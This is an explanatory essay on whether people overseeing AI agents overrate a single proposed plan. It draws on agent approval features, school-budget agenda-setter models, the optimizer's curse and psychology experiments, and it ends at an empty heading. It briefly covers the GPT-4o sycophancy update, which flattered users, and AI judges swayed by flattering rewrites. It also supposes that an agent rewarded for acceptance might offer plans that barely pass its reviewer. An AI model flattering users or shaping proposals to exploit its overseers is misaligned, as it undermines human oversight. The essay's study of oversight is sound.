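# Do Human Overseers Overrate AI Proposals Shown Without Alternatives?

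## What does it mean to approve a lone AI proposal?

Human oversight of AI means watching what an AI system does and stepping in when it goes wrong. In 2026 much of this work concerns agents, which are AI systems that take a goal in plain language, break it into steps and carry out the steps with software tools. Passi and Singh point out in *The Oversight Fallacy* that a user who sets an agent to work hands over both the labour and "discretion", the judgement about which procedure to follow. A common safeguard is to make the agent stop and show a person its plan or next step, which the person can approve or reject before the agent continues.

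Suppose a hospital keeps its outpatient appointments in an ageing database, and a manager asks an AI agent to move them to a new one. The agent proposes to close online booking on Friday evening, copy every record, run some checks, and open the new database on Monday morning. The manager can approve or reject the plan. It looks competent, so the manager approves it. Now suppose the agent had also proposed a staged move, one clinic at a time, so that a fault in the first week would disrupt only one clinic's bookings. Shown both plans, the same manager would choose the staged one.

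### Approving and choosing

The manager here is the overseer, or reviewer, who decides whether an AI's proposal goes ahead. The weekend move is a lone proposal, a single plan that the reviewer approves or rejects without seeing alternatives. If the manager rejects it, the hospital keeps using the old database. That is the fallback, meaning whatever happens if the reviewer rejects every proposal.

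Approving a lone proposal means judging that it beats the fallback or clears some standard the reviewer has in mind, while choosing means judging which of several options is best. A reviewer can reach different answers in the two tasks without any lapse of judgement. If the staged move is better than the weekend move, and both are better than the old database, a well-informed manager can approve the weekend move on Tuesday, when it is the only proposal, and pick the staged move on Wednesday, when both are available. If the weekend move were worse than the old database, approving it would be a mistake whether or not another option was available.

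The consequences of waiting for a better proposal can also determine whether to approve the current one. A hospital has good reason to accept a mediocre plan if its supplier stops supporting the old database next month, but it can reasonably send the same plan back if the old database will keep working for another three years.

Researchers on judgement distinguish separate evaluation, in which a person judges one option by itself, from joint evaluation, in which a person judges two or more side by side. People who build and test AI models make the same distinction. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) uses "absolute feedback" for scoring one response on a fixed scale and "relative feedback" for comparing responses. Both methods have known weaknesses. Different judges use a scale differently, and a response's score is a poor guide to how it would fare against another.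 Comparisons can be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A, and the verdict can depend on which other options are in the set.

### Where reviewers meet lone proposals

Coding agents offer the nearest thing to the hospital manager's position. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, part of the documentation for the company's coding agent Claude Code, describes a "plan mode" in which the agent reads files, runs commands to explore and writes a plan without editing the source code. When the plan is ready, the user sees it together with three options:

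- "Yes, and use auto mode" approves the plan and lets the agent work while a second AI model, a classifier, reviews its actions in the user's place.
- "Yes, manually approve edits" approves the plan, and the user then reviews each edit.
- "No, keep planning" keeps the agent in plan mode, and the user tells it what to change.

The user can also open the plan in a text editor and rewrite it. Claude Code blocks edits until the user approves, except in sessions where the user has allowed all permission checks to be bypassed.

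So a real reviewer can do more than the manager in the example, who can only approve or reject. This mostly helps someone who already has a change in mind. Anthropic describes no step that shows a second plan beside the first. A manager who has not thought of a staged move could still ask the agent for alternatives, but nothing in the approval step prompts them to.

Plan mode is also optional. On Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans, Claude Code sessions normally start in auto mode, where the classifier reviews the agent's actions. It blocks actions that go beyond the user's request, touch unfamiliar infrastructure or seem to stem from hostile text the agent has read. By default it also blocks production migrations, which would include a migration of a hospital's live appointment database. The classifier checks whether an action is safe and authorized, but not whether there was a better way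 to do the job.

Other companies have built similar approval steps. xAI's *Plan Mode* lets the user approve a plan, request changes, comment on particular lines or quit, and this review still appears when the user has turned on automatic approval for everything else. xAI acknowledges that the step blocks the agent's editing tools but that shell commands can still write to files before the user approves the plan. Snowflake's *Agent mode and Plan mode* covers an agent that can run database commands, including ones that alter tables and their records, and that can first produce a plan for the user to "review and approve". An agent that proposes a database move and waits for approval is therefore an ordinary product.

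Agents that operate a web browser or a whole computer tend to ask for approval later, and about less. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* tells users that ChatGPT will ask for confirmation in the chat before steps that are hard to reverse or commit the user to something, such as a booking or a payment. For developers who build their own agents, OpenAI's *Computer use* recommends letting the agent do as much safe work as it can and pausing "exactly when the next action would create external risk". It says the request should explain the action, the risk and how the agent will apply the data or change, but it does not mention alternatives.

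It makes sense to ask late because the user then knows exactly what is about to happen, but the agent has already settled the route. In the hospital, the agent would ask the manager on Friday evening, with the copy ready and booking about to close, whether to switch over now. It would already have used the discretion that Passi and Singh describe. They warn that a user with too little information or control gives only nominal oversight, and they count approval prompts among the features that can create only the appearance of supervision.

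The yes-or-no form is partly a design convention. Cloudscape (2025), a design system for web applications from Amazon Web Services, recommends "an explicit approve or reject decision" for a single consequential action, lighter checks for routine actions, and an extra confirmation for irreversible ones. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes a similar approval card, which presents one proposed action in a connected app and lets the user deny it, allow it once or, in some cases, allow similar actions in future.

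Browser agents also show how approval can shift from whole plans to single actions. In the older side panel described in Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*, a user who chooses manual approval sees a plan that lists the websites and the approach, and can click "Approve plan" or "Make changes". The newer panel shows no plan. Its default setting is automatic approval, and a user who chooses the manual setting allows or denies each action in turn. Users of the newer panel therefore never see a whole approach that they could compare with alternatives.

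The overseer can be another AI agent. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the coding agent Codex sends approval requests to the user by default, but the user can route them to a reviewer agent instead. The reviewer looks for data leaks, attempts to find credentials, lasting damage to security and destructive actions. According to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview*, agents that organisations set up in ChatGPT need human approval by default for any action that can write or change data, though whoever builds the agent can configure this.

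People also judge lone answers when developers train models, though comparisons are more common. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people's judgments of a model's answers determine the reward it is trained to maximize. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes training on rankings, where a rater picks the best of two or more answers, as common practice, and scoring a single answer from 1 to 5 as a simple alternative. In the approval steps above, by contrast, a user of the deployed model sees a single proposal.

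When developers train models on data from finished products, they are again using judgments of single proposals. Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its autocompletion model on which suggestions users accept and reject, and the model handles over 400 million requests a day. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report a similar method for Cursor's coding agent. They turn users' responses into rewards and can release an improved version as often as every five hours. They expect longer tasks to change the feedback, because the user will then be judging "a complete outcome rather than a single edit in isolation". That user would see more of the work, but still only one version of it. Accepting an edit in this setting also makes similar edits more likely for all users.

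The lack of an alternative doesn't explain every bad verdict, though. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model noticeably more flattering, and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers as a reward signal, and that such feedback can favour agreeable answers. But OpenAI had also tested the new model on a small group of users before launch, and they seemed to like it. Tests of this kind measure side-by-side preferences, among other things. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update because of the users' positive response, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

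### Three claims about lone approval

A critic of lone proposals may have any of three claims in mind, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | In the hospital | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewer overrates the plan | The manager thinks the weekend move safer than it is | The reviewer's estimate, and an independent measure of how good the plan is |
| The verdict would change if rivals were in view | The manager approves the weekend move alone but picks the staged move when both are there | The same plan before two randomly assigned groups of reviewers, one with rivals in view and one without |
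| The approval leads to a worse result | Patients lose more appointments than they would have lost under the staged move | Outcomes under both procedures, including the cost of producing and reading the rivals |

Approval doesn't by itself show overrating. Suppose the manager estimates an 80 per cent chance of a smooth Monday, and four in five such moves do go smoothly. The estimate is right, and approval may be right too. To show overrating, a researcher has to record estimates as well as approvals, over enough plans to tell poor estimates from bad luck. To show that the overrating comes from the lack of alternatives, rather than from the agent's fluent prose or a general habit of trusting machines, the researcher also has to vary whether alternatives appear.

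A change of verdict is easier to produce, partly because any decent alternative shown beside the weekend move will draw some managers away from it. Fewer will then approve the weekend move, even if nobody thinks less of it. A manager might rate it seven out of ten both alone and beside a staged move rated nine, but approve it only when it is shown alone. An experiment that records only choices cannot distinguish this manager from one whose opinion of the weekend move fell on seeing the alternative.

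A changed verdict is also not enough to tell us which verdict was better. Tripathi and colleagues used four AI models as judges and took pairs of answers on which each judge already had a preference. They rewrote the losing answer to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering, and asked again. The judges' preference flipped in about 35 per cent of cases when they compared the two answers directly, and in about 9 per cent when they scored each answer alone. In a separate test with answers of equal quality, the judges gave equal scores 85 to 93 per cent of the time when scoring each answer alone, but declared a tie in only 2 to 7 per cent of direct comparisons. Comparing answers directly seems to have led the judges to give small differences in style too much weight. Human managers may make the same mistake, but the study didn't test them.

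In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), experts judged the same images both in pairs and on a scale from 1 to 5. They agreed more when they compared images in pairs. Kendall's W, a measure of agreement that runs from 0 to 1, was 0.795 for the comparisons and 0.697 for the ratings. Comparison is therefore the more consistent way to rank images, but the rankings could still be wrong, because experts can share a bias and no later outcome will show which image was better.

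The claim about results is the hardest to test, and it matters most to a hospital. The manager might be wrong to prefer the staged move, because two databases that run in parallel for weeks can end up with different records and double-book patients. In that case, seeing the alternative would have changed the manager's decision and led to a worse result. A hospital carries out only one plan and never learns how the other would have gone, so researchers need tasks with known right answers, or many comparable decisions made under different procedures.

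*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of 12 people each, using tasks whose answers the researchers could check. Participants worked with Magentic-UI, a system in which users can edit an agent's plan before it starts and must approve irreversible actions. In the first study, people working with the agent had to find out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and 10 of 12 attempts ended in a wrong answer. Being able to review the plan did not prevent those errors. But the study had no comparison group that saw rival plans, so the errors are not evidence that showing a single plan caused them.

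In the last of the three studies, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested a new display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster with it (Hedges' g = −0.65, a difference of 0.65 standard deviations between the averages). Their accuracy hardly changed (g = 0.18), but when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right (g = 0.85). These figures are rough because the study had 12 participants, but they show why confidence is a poor measure of performance, since a display can make people more confident in the wrong answers they accept while leaving their accuracy about the same. Participants checked one answer at a time, so the study does not establish whether a competing answer would have changed their minds.

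## When is approving a lone proposal a mistake?

If keeping the old database is worth 0, the weekend move is worth 40, and the staged move, which the hospital manager never sees, is worth 70, then a manager who judges the weekend move correctly approves it because it is better than keeping the old database. The hospital ends up 30 worse off than it would have been with the staged move. A more suspicious manager who rejected the weekend move would leave the hospital 70 worse off.

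Suppose instead that the weekend move is worth −10, because faults in the copied records will outweigh the new database's benefits, but the manager thinks it is worth +15. This overestimate of 25 leads the manager to approve the move, which leaves the hospital 10 worse off than rejecting it would. The same error would do no harm with a plan worth 40, because the manager would approve it whether it looked worth 40 or 65. Overrating a lone proposal does harm only when the plan is worse than the fallback but looks better.

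Experiments would have to measure how often people overrate lone options in this way, but the arithmetic already shows two separate problems. A second plan can recover the missing 30, but avoiding the loss of 10 requires a better estimate of how the proposed plan compares with the fallback, which a second plan may not provide.

### When the proposer knows what will pass

In both examples the plan's value was effectively random, but a proposer may choose a plan with the reviewer's standard in mind. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, analyzed this case with what economists now call the agenda-setter model. Their proposer is a public body, such as a school board, that puts a budget to a local vote. Only the board can make a proposal, and it wants the largest budget that will pass. Voters face a "take it or leave it" choice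 between that proposal and a fallback set by law, such as last year's budget or no budget at all. Each voter has an ideal level of spending and likes a budget less the further it is from that ideal. The board knows these preferences.

Suppose a single reviewer's ideal is 10, the fallback if they reject the proposal is 4, and they dislike an excess as much as an equal shortfall. They would then approve anything between 4 and 16, because it is closer to 10 than the fallback is. A proposer who wants a large number will ask for just under 16. The reviewer is right to approve but gains almost nothing, since 15.9 is nearly as far from 10 as 4 is.

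The ceiling is twice the ideal minus the fallback. *Economic Incentives and Political Institutions* (Romer, Rosenthal and Munley, 1987) uses this formula for the same case. If the fallback drops from 4 to 0, the ceiling rises from 16 to 20, and if the fallback rises to 8, the ceiling falls to 12. A rival proposer would also lower the figure, because a reviewer offered both 12 and 15.9 would choose 12, and a third proposer could then win with 11.

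Romer and Rosenthal illustrate the effect of the fallback with a highway department that wants to replace a bridge. The worse the old bridge is, the more expensive a replacement voters will approve, although a standard cost-benefit analysis would determine what size of new bridge is worthwhile without regard to the old one. If the old bridge is bad enough, the department wins approval for a design even though every voter would prefer a cheaper one. Similarly, when a hospital's supplier is about to end support, the deadline justifies accepting a mediocre plan but also gives the proposer more room to offer one.

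Lone proposals have advantages even in this model. Romer and Rosenthal note that a controlled agenda always produces a decision, and with little effort, whereas majorities choosing among several budgets can cycle without settling on one. A rival proposal can also do harm. According to *Sophisticated Voting on Competing Ballot Measures* (2010), which analyses elections with two proposals, a rival can bring the outcome closer to what the median voter wants if people vote strategically, but if they vote naively, opponents of change can use a rival to block it.

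The model assumes that the proposer and the reviewer want different things and that the proposer knows what the reviewer will accept. A coding agent has no budget to enlarge, but training could give it a similar incentive. If a developer rewards the agent only for whether users accept its plans, a plan that barely meets the user's standard gets the same reward as the best plan available. This is an inference from the model, and the school votes below don't test it.

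Romer and Rosenthal also assume that voters understand the proposal perfectly. Lupia (1992) drops that assumption in a model of referendums in which the proposer is fully informed, while voters know the status quo better than the alternative and are unsure what the proposer wants. A manager who has run the old database for years and has just seen the agent's plan is closer to the position of Lupia's voters. Such a manager can lose both by seeing only the plan that suits the proposer and by misjudging it.

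### What happened in school budget votes

Oregon offered a good test because past spending determined each school district's fallback, the amount of tax it could raise without asking its voters. That amount was based on what the district had spent in 1916, increased by 6 per cent a year. It was enough to run the schools in some districts but far too little in others. If school boards proposed whatever the median voter wanted, the fallback should not affect spending, but if they used their control of the agenda, districts with low fallbacks should spend more.

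Districts with very low fallbacks did spend more. In *If at First You Don't Succeed*, Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal (1982) studied 111 Oregon districts that voted on budgets for the 1971–72 school year. They estimated that a fallback below about $211 per student was too low to keep the schools open, and that boards just below this line proposed budgets 14.3 per cent higher than boards just above it. The threat of closure was real, since some districts had shut their schools for months after losing a vote. Romer and colleagues give a similar figure, about 15 per cent, in their summary of the wider Oregon research. They add that districts that held no vote spent over 99 per cent of what the law allowed without one, as the model predicts for boards whose fallback is already generous.

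The voters also seem to have misjudged the fallback. Oregon gave districts a grant averaging about $229 per student, but Ladha and colleagues' estimates are consistent with voters ignoring this money. With the grant counted, nearly every district was above the closure line, so boards benefited from a threat of closure that was partly imaginary. A hospital manager who wrongly believes that the old database will fail next week would make the same kind of mistake, even if they judged the agent's plan correctly.

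Rejecting a budget did little to improve the next proposal. Voters in 42 of the 111 districts turned down the first budget. In 16 of those districts the board resubmitted the same budget, and in three it asked for slightly more. Only ten boards cut their request by more than 2 per cent, yet 25 of the 42 second votes passed. Ladha and colleagues suggest that the threat of closure brought out more supporters and may have changed some minds. They cite a Michigan district where voters rejected a budget and then, with a higher turnout, approved an identical one. Rejecting a proposal is therefore a weak remedy when the same proposer can submit it again.

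Districts with low spending in 1916 may also have differed in other ways, so a comparison between districts leaves room for other explanations. A later change in Oregon law helps address this. From 1987 to 1990, the state guaranteed each district at least its previous year's spending if a vote failed. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal found in *The twilight of the setter* that this guarantee sharply limited boards' ability to use the fallback as a threat. Voters still considered one proposal at a time, but the better fallback protected them. *Political Markets, Property Tax Referenda, and Local School Spending*, which covers Oregon votes from 1981 to 1986, attributes the tactic mainly to large districts, where boards used low fallbacks and the implied threat of closure to win more spending than voters wanted.

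The evidence from New York supported the model less strongly. Romer and colleagues examined 544 New York districts in 1975–76, where a failed vote led to a reduced budget that kept schools open but might cut activities such as sports between schools. A board that wants as much money as possible should ask for the most that voters will narrowly approve. Votes in large districts were indeed close, but small districts often approved their budgets by overwhelming margins, as if their boards had aimed for what the typical voter wanted. Romer and colleagues concluded that size mattered mainly because opinion varies more in large districts. They could not measure the fallback budget in districts that never had to use it.

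The model also predicts that a proposer allowed to offer either one budget or two will offer one, as Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal (2014) explain in *Some Simple Tests of Rational Voting and Agenda Setting*. If this holds in AI oversight, allowing a proposer to present alternatives would achieve little without requiring it.

Proposers can shape a plan's contents as well as its cost. In *How Political Institutions Shape Education Spending*, Biasi, Lafortune and Schönholzer (2025) applied an agenda-setter model to 7,511 votes on borrowing for school buildings in eight US states. They estimated that voters preferred extra classroom space while districts preferred upgrades such as athletic facilities. In 2000 California lowered the vote share such proposals needed from two-thirds to 55 per cent. *Relaxing Electoral Constraints in Local Education Funding* (2022) reports that under this more lenient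 review, districts made larger proposals, which drew less support, and approved spending doubled.

But Biasi and colleagues also simulated the old, stricter rule, and found that voters would have approved smaller projects and student achievement would have grown 19 per cent less. A proposer's power over the agenda can push a decision away from what reviewers want without making the outcome worse.

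All this evidence comes from public votes in which thousands of people judged officials with known interests. It supports the claim that a bad fallback lets a sole proposer ask for more, but it is weak evidence of how one person judges an AI agent's plan.

### What is one more proposal worth?

Suppose now that the agent isn't trying to exploit the manager and that each new plan is a fresh attempt, some better and some worse. The manager has a plan worth x and can ask for another. The manager switches if the new plan is better, gaining the difference in value, and otherwise keeps the old one and gains nothing.

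Let the values of plans follow a normal distribution, the bell curve, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Write z for the number of standard deviations by which the plan in hand exceeds the mean, so that z = (x − μ)/σ. The average gain adds up every possible improvement, weighted by how likely it is:

σ ∫ (t − z) φ(t) dt, taken from z to infinity, = σ[φ(z) − z(1 − Φ(z))]

Here φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z, and Φ(z) is the share of the area under the curve to the left of z. The result follows because the term with t integrates to φ(z), and the term with z integrates to z times the share to the right of z.

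| Plan in hand | Chance that a new plan is better | Average gain from asking |
|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation below the mean | 84% | 1.08σ |
| At the mean | 50% | 0.40σ |
| One standard deviation above | 16% | 0.08σ |
| Two standard deviations above | 2% | 0.01σ |

The gain from seeing another proposal falls quickly as the first one gets better. Suppose plans for moving the database differ by a standard deviation of 50 lost appointments. If the weekend move is an average plan, getting another proposal and choosing the better of the two saves 20 appointments on average. If the weekend move is one standard deviation better than average, the average saving is about four appointments, and at two standard deviations it is less than half an appointment.

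The manager has to weigh this against the time it takes to read a second plan and any harm from the delay. If the time and harm together are equivalent to five appointments, or 0.1σ, the manager should ask again only when the plan in hand is less than about 0.9 standard deviations above average. Almost any reading time is too much for a routine edit to a file, where σ is tiny, but it may be worth reading several plans for a change to a hospital's live appointment records.

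If every new plan takes the same effort to review and earlier plans stay available, the threshold of 0.9 also holds for the third and fourth plans, and the manager should take the first plan that clears it. Herbert Simon, the American economist and psychologist, called this kind of behaviour satisficing, which means accepting the first option that meets a set standard instead of searching for the best. Simon thought people adjust the standard with experience rather than work it out from a formula. They raise it when good options turn up easily and lower it when they don't. On this view, a manager who approves a lone proposal may be behaving sensibly even when fairly sure that a better plan exists.

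A manager who has seen only one plan doesn't know z, because a fluent, competent-looking plan could be average or exceptional. If the manager has no idea where the plan ranks, the right figure is the average over all the possibilities, which is 0.56σ, or 28 appointments. This is higher than the 0.40σ for an average plan because the plan might be poor, and replacing a poor plan gains a lot. The figure is smaller if the manager would have rejected poor plans anyway and kept the old database.

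The formula also assumes that the second plan is a fresh attempt and that the manager can tell which of the two plans is better. An Oregon board that resubmits its budget adds no new option, and neither does an AI model that rewords its first plan.

### Errors that survive a comparison

Suppose the agent writes so persuasively that every plan looks better than it is by the same amount, b. Two plans with true values v₁ and v₂ then look worth v₁ + b and v₂ + b. The difference is still v₁ − v₂, so the manager ranks them correctly however large b is. But no agent is arguing for the fallback, the old database, so its value f isn't inflated. When the manager compares the better plan, with true value v, to the fallback, its apparent advantage is v + b − f, which is too large by b.

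With b at 25, the manager might see this:

| Option | True value | How it looks |
|---|---|---|
| Weekend move | −10 | +15 |
| Staged move | −4 | +21 |
| Keep the old database | 0 | 0 |

If the manager sees only the weekend move, they approve it and the hospital loses 10. Seeing both moves leads them to pick the staged one, which reduces the loss to 4. The right decision was to reject both, but the manager can't tell that by comparing the two plans, or even by seeing five more from the same agent. The manager needs evidence about b itself, such as how earlier moves proposed by this agent turned out, and can then require a plan to beat the fallback by at least b.

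Overrating both proposals leaves their ranking intact only if they are overrated equally. If the staged move is described dully and the weekend move confidently, the manager may also rank them wrongly. Tripathi and colleagues' AI judges made this kind of error, often changing their preference when the losing answer became more assertive or flattering.

Even an unbiased manager tends to overrate the winner of a comparison. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave this effect its name. When someone estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate, they are more likely to have overestimated that option than the others. The estimate for the chosen option can therefore be too high on average, even when the estimates for every option are right on average.

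Suppose a manager compares two plans whose true values have a standard deviation of 10, and the manager's errors in judging them average zero and also have a standard deviation of 10. The manager's estimates then have a standard deviation of 14.1, the square root of 10² + 10². The higher of two draws from a normal distribution is on average 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, so the better-looking plan looks worth 8.0 more than an average plan. Half the variance in the estimates comes from real differences and half from error, so on average the plan is really worth only 4.0 more than an average plan, which is 4.0 less than the manager expected.

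The manager was still right to compare, because a plan picked at random would have been worth no more than the average. Gelman (2026) says in *The optimizer's curse* that the problem is an over-optimistic estimate of value, not a bad decision. Gelman agrees that the mathematics is similar to that of the winner's curse, in which the company that wins a contract with the lowest bid has probably underestimated the cost.

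The general result can be proved by comparing the chosen plan with the truly best plan. The chosen plan's estimated value is at least as high, and its true value is no higher. So its error, meaning its estimate minus its true value, is at least as large as the best plan's error. If the estimates are unbiased, the best plan's error averages zero, so the chosen plan's error must average zero or more.

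The disappointment grows with the number of options. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces Smith and Winkler's figures for equally good options. On average, the chosen option falls short of its estimate by 0.56 standard deviations of the estimates when there are two options, 0.85 when there are three and 1.54 when there are ten. Real differences between the options reduce the effect, though less than Smith and Winkler first thought. Their *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) raises the average disappointment for three options spaced one standard deviation apart from 0.22 to 0.54. People in that case would pick the best option 73 per cent of the time.

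The over-optimism leads to a bad decision when it makes a plan look better than the fallback even though the plan is worse. Suppose the average plan for moving the database is worth 6 less than keeping the old one. On average, the better-looking of two plans then looks worth 2 more than keeping the old database but is really worth 2 less. A manager who takes the winner's score at face value approves a move the hospital should have rejected.

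Showing the manager only one proposal doesn't prevent this, because approval is itself a selection. If the average plan is as good as the fallback and the manager approves whatever looks better than the fallback, the approved plans look worth 11.3 on average but are worth 5.6. The agent may also have made a selection before the manager saw anything. If it drafted ten plans, scored them and submitted only the highest-scoring one, that plan's score is probably too high.

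An error shared by all the options doesn't cause the optimizer's curse, but the whole error remains in the comparison with the fallback, as b did. In an example from Smith and Winkler, two equally good options each have an even chance of looking too good or too bad. If the errors are independent, at least one option looks too good 75 per cent of the time, and the person picks it. If both options always err together, the chance is 50 per cent, and the chosen option is no more overrated than the other. Two strategies for developing an oil field might err together because both rely on the same estimate of how much oil is there.

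Smith and Winkler recommend lowering estimates towards what one would have expected before the analysis. In the example with two plans, the manager should believe half of any apparent advantage over the average plan. To do this, the manager needs some idea of how much plans really vary and how large the errors are, and Ben-Haim asks where those figures would come from. Ben-Haim instead proposes a form of satisficing, in which the manager sets a minimum acceptable result and prefers the plan whose estimate could have the largest error, relative to its uncertainty, without the result falling below that minimum.

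Suppose the weekend move looks worth 60, give or take 20, and the staged move looks worth 50, give or take 5. If the hospital needs at least 40, the weekend estimate can be too high by one margin of error (20) and the staged estimate by two (10), so the staged move is safer despite its lower score. If the hospital needs at least 48, the weekend move is safer, because its estimate can be too high by 0.6 of a margin and the staged estimate by only 0.4. The method also works on a lone proposal. The plan at the start looked worth 15 more than the fallback, give or take 20, so it would be worse than the fallback if the estimate were too high by more than three-quarters of a margin. A manager who required a full margin would have rejected that plan, but would also reject some good ones.

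## Do people overrate an option they judge alone?

The manager who valued the weekend move at +15 when it was really worth −10 is made up, but psychologists have run many experiments to test whether real people make this kind of mistake, mostly with consumers and business managers. Participants judged hotels, detergents, job candidates, product launches and lawsuits, but never an AI's plan. The findings therefore apply to the hospital only if a manager judges an agent's proposal in much the same way.

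### Measuring overrating when tastes differ

If researchers choose at random which option each person judges, they can show that a group of people overrates options. They can't show that one person likes a hotel too much, because tastes differ and the hotel has no agreed true value.

Suppose a hospital has three plans for moving its database, and two managers score them out of 10. A plan's lead is its score minus the average score of the other two plans.

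| | Weekend move | Staged move | Overnight move | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First manager's score | 9 | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| First manager's lead | +4.5 | 0 | −4.5 | 0 |
| Second manager's score | 4 | 5 | 9 | 6 |
| Second manager's lead | −3 | −1.5 | +4.5 | 0 |

The managers disagree about which plan is best, but each manager's leads average zero, as they would with any scores. With n plans, each score adds its full value to its own plan's lead and subtracts 1/(n − 1) of its value from each of the other n − 1 leads, so the leads sum to zero.

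Suppose a researcher assigns each of several hundred managers one of the three plans at random and asks how it compares with the other two. The assigned plan is the focal option, meaning the one a person focuses on while the others stay in the background. Some managers get their favourite and others get the plan they like least, so the answers should average about zero. If they average +1, the managers are rating a plan more highly because it is the one they were assigned.

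The same reasoning applies to probabilities. If each person estimates how likely a randomly drawn option is to be the best of four, the answers should average 25 per cent. An average of 40 per cent would be too high, whatever people's tastes. Similarly, Posavac, Fitzsimons and colleagues (2005), in *Applying Social Cognition to Consumer-Focused Strategy*, describe people's estimates of several companies' market shares adding up to well over 100 per cent, which is impossible.

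This kind of test shows only that people overrate an option relative to the others in its set. The option may still be better than the fallback.

### Hotels, detergents and business strategies

A group led by Steven Posavac, Frank Kardes and David Sanbonmatsu has done most of this research. In an early experiment, they used a spinner to pick one of four charities for each participant, who then answered questions about the importance of that charity's work. Participants rated the charity more favourably than its random selection could justify. They were also more likely to choose it for a donation and willing to give it more money.

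In 2004 the group named this tendency the brand positivity effect. In their first experiment under that name, as Posavac, Fitzsimons and colleagues describe it, each participant rated one well-known, well-regarded hotel chain, again picked at random, from a set of four. The researchers gave some participants a second mental task to do at the same time, and prompted some to consider other chains. People overrated their chain when they had neither the task nor the prompt, and either one greatly reduced the effect.

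The result with the extra task is surprising because distraction usually makes judgement worse. The researchers' explanation is that people need spare attention to build a favourable picture of the chain in front of them. If so, a manager who studies the weekend move carefully and thinks about nothing else may overrate it more than one who skims it, though the one who skims could still miss a fault in the plan.

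In another of the 2004 experiments, adult consumers in a shopping mall rated a laundry detergent and then chose a box to take home. They were more likely to take the brand they had just rated, unless the researchers had prompted them to think about other brands. In a related set of experiments, people overestimated the chance that a particular team would win a basketball game, and bet more on it as a result.

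Knowing the product category seems to reduce overrating. In 2005 the group reported three more experiments with a total of 259 students and adult consumers. People again overrated brands they judged in isolation, but experts did so much less than novices. In a study of hotels, the experts were shoppers who called themselves "very" or "extremely" knowledgeable about first-class hotels. Shoppers who expected to stay in such a hotel on their next trip were also more accurate than those who didn't. But the researchers could not assign expertise at random, so the experts may have differed from the novices in other ways.

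Of these experiments, the closest to the hospital manager's position are in *Focus induced tunnel vision in managerial judgment and decision making* (Posavac, Kardes and Brakus, 2010), which reports four studies of business decisions. In the product launch study, participants imagined that they ran a computer company and had to launch one of four prototypes. According to an earlier account of this experiment, the participants had an average of six years' work experience. The prototypes had different strengths but were equally good overall, and each participant evaluated one chosen at random.

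Participants overestimated both the chance that their randomly drawn prototype was the best and the number of board members who would support it. They also chose it for launch too often. Participants in the second study showed the same pattern when they considered ways to revive a company's stagnant paint sales, such as spending more on advertising or research.

Posavac, Kardes and Brakus then examined how people searched for information, and in the last study they found the same tunnel vision among experienced executives. They also found that a debiasing procedure helped. Experience did not protect the executives, although expertise had protected the hotel customers. This may be because the hotel experts knew the competing chains, while a person can know a lot about management in general and little about the particular options. For example, a hospital manager may have run many projects without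 ever moving a database.

The group's most recent paper, *On the robustness of the brand positivity effect* (Posavac, Gaffney and Kardes, 2024), reports five experiments on a product, a service, an experience and a public good. People favoured the focal option in their ratings, stated choices and real choices. The effect appeared whether or not people were naturally impulsive, so choosing less impulsive reviewers would probably not prevent it.

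### How selective processing works

The group's explanation is selective processing, which means testing whether the focal option is good enough by looking mainly for support for it, without testing its rivals. Sanbonmatsu, Posavac and colleagues (1998), in *Selective hypothesis testing*, set out the process and reviewed the evidence for it. A manager might go through it like this:

1. The manager takes up one possibility, that the weekend move is a good way to change databases.
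2. The manager looks for things that should be true if it is. Few patients book at weekends, and the plan copies every record.
3. The manager gives unclear evidence a favourable reading, so that "run some checks" sounds like thorough testing.
4. The manager compares the support with a standard. If there is enough, the manager accepts the plan and stops looking. If there isn't, the manager turns to another possibility.

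In a comparative judgement, an option has to meet the standard and also beat the alternatives. Sanbonmatsu and colleagues give the example of predicting which basketball team will win the championship. A person can compare all the strong teams, or can consider only the Chicago Bulls, decide that they look like champions, and stop. Someone who does this may never notice that another team looks even more like champions.

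This shortcut fails when the evidence for the option being judged supports its rivals just as well. The staged move would also copy every record, so the copying gives the manager no reason to prefer the weekend move. The psychologist Peter Wason demonstrated a related failure in 1960 by telling people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a rule and letting them test their guesses with other sets of three. Many guessed "consecutive even numbers" and tried sets such as 8, 10, 12, which fitted. The rule was that the numbers increased, and they would have found their mistake by trying 1, 2, 3.

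People can still discover that an option they judge alone is bad. Sanbonmatsu and colleagues note that expected evidence sometimes doesn't turn up, and that people often pay more attention to information that contradicts their expectations. If the plan left some records behind, the manager would probably notice.

The wording of the task also matters. Sanbonmatsu and colleagues distinguish asking whether a particular option is best from asking which option is best, and people more readily answer the first question without comparing anything. An approval prompt resembles the first question, because the overseer decides whether to go ahead. People may also infer that somebody had a good reason to put an option forward, even if the choice was arbitrary. In the hospital, this inference could be partly right, because a capable agent may have rejected worse plans before it proposed the weekend move.

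Sanbonmatsu and colleagues think selective testing can be reasonable, because it saves time and works well when a person has reliable standards. This fits the finding about hotel experts, who may know what a good hotel is like without picturing three others. A manager who has overseen twenty database moves could also use selective testing safely. It resembles Simon's satisficing.

### Features the description leaves out

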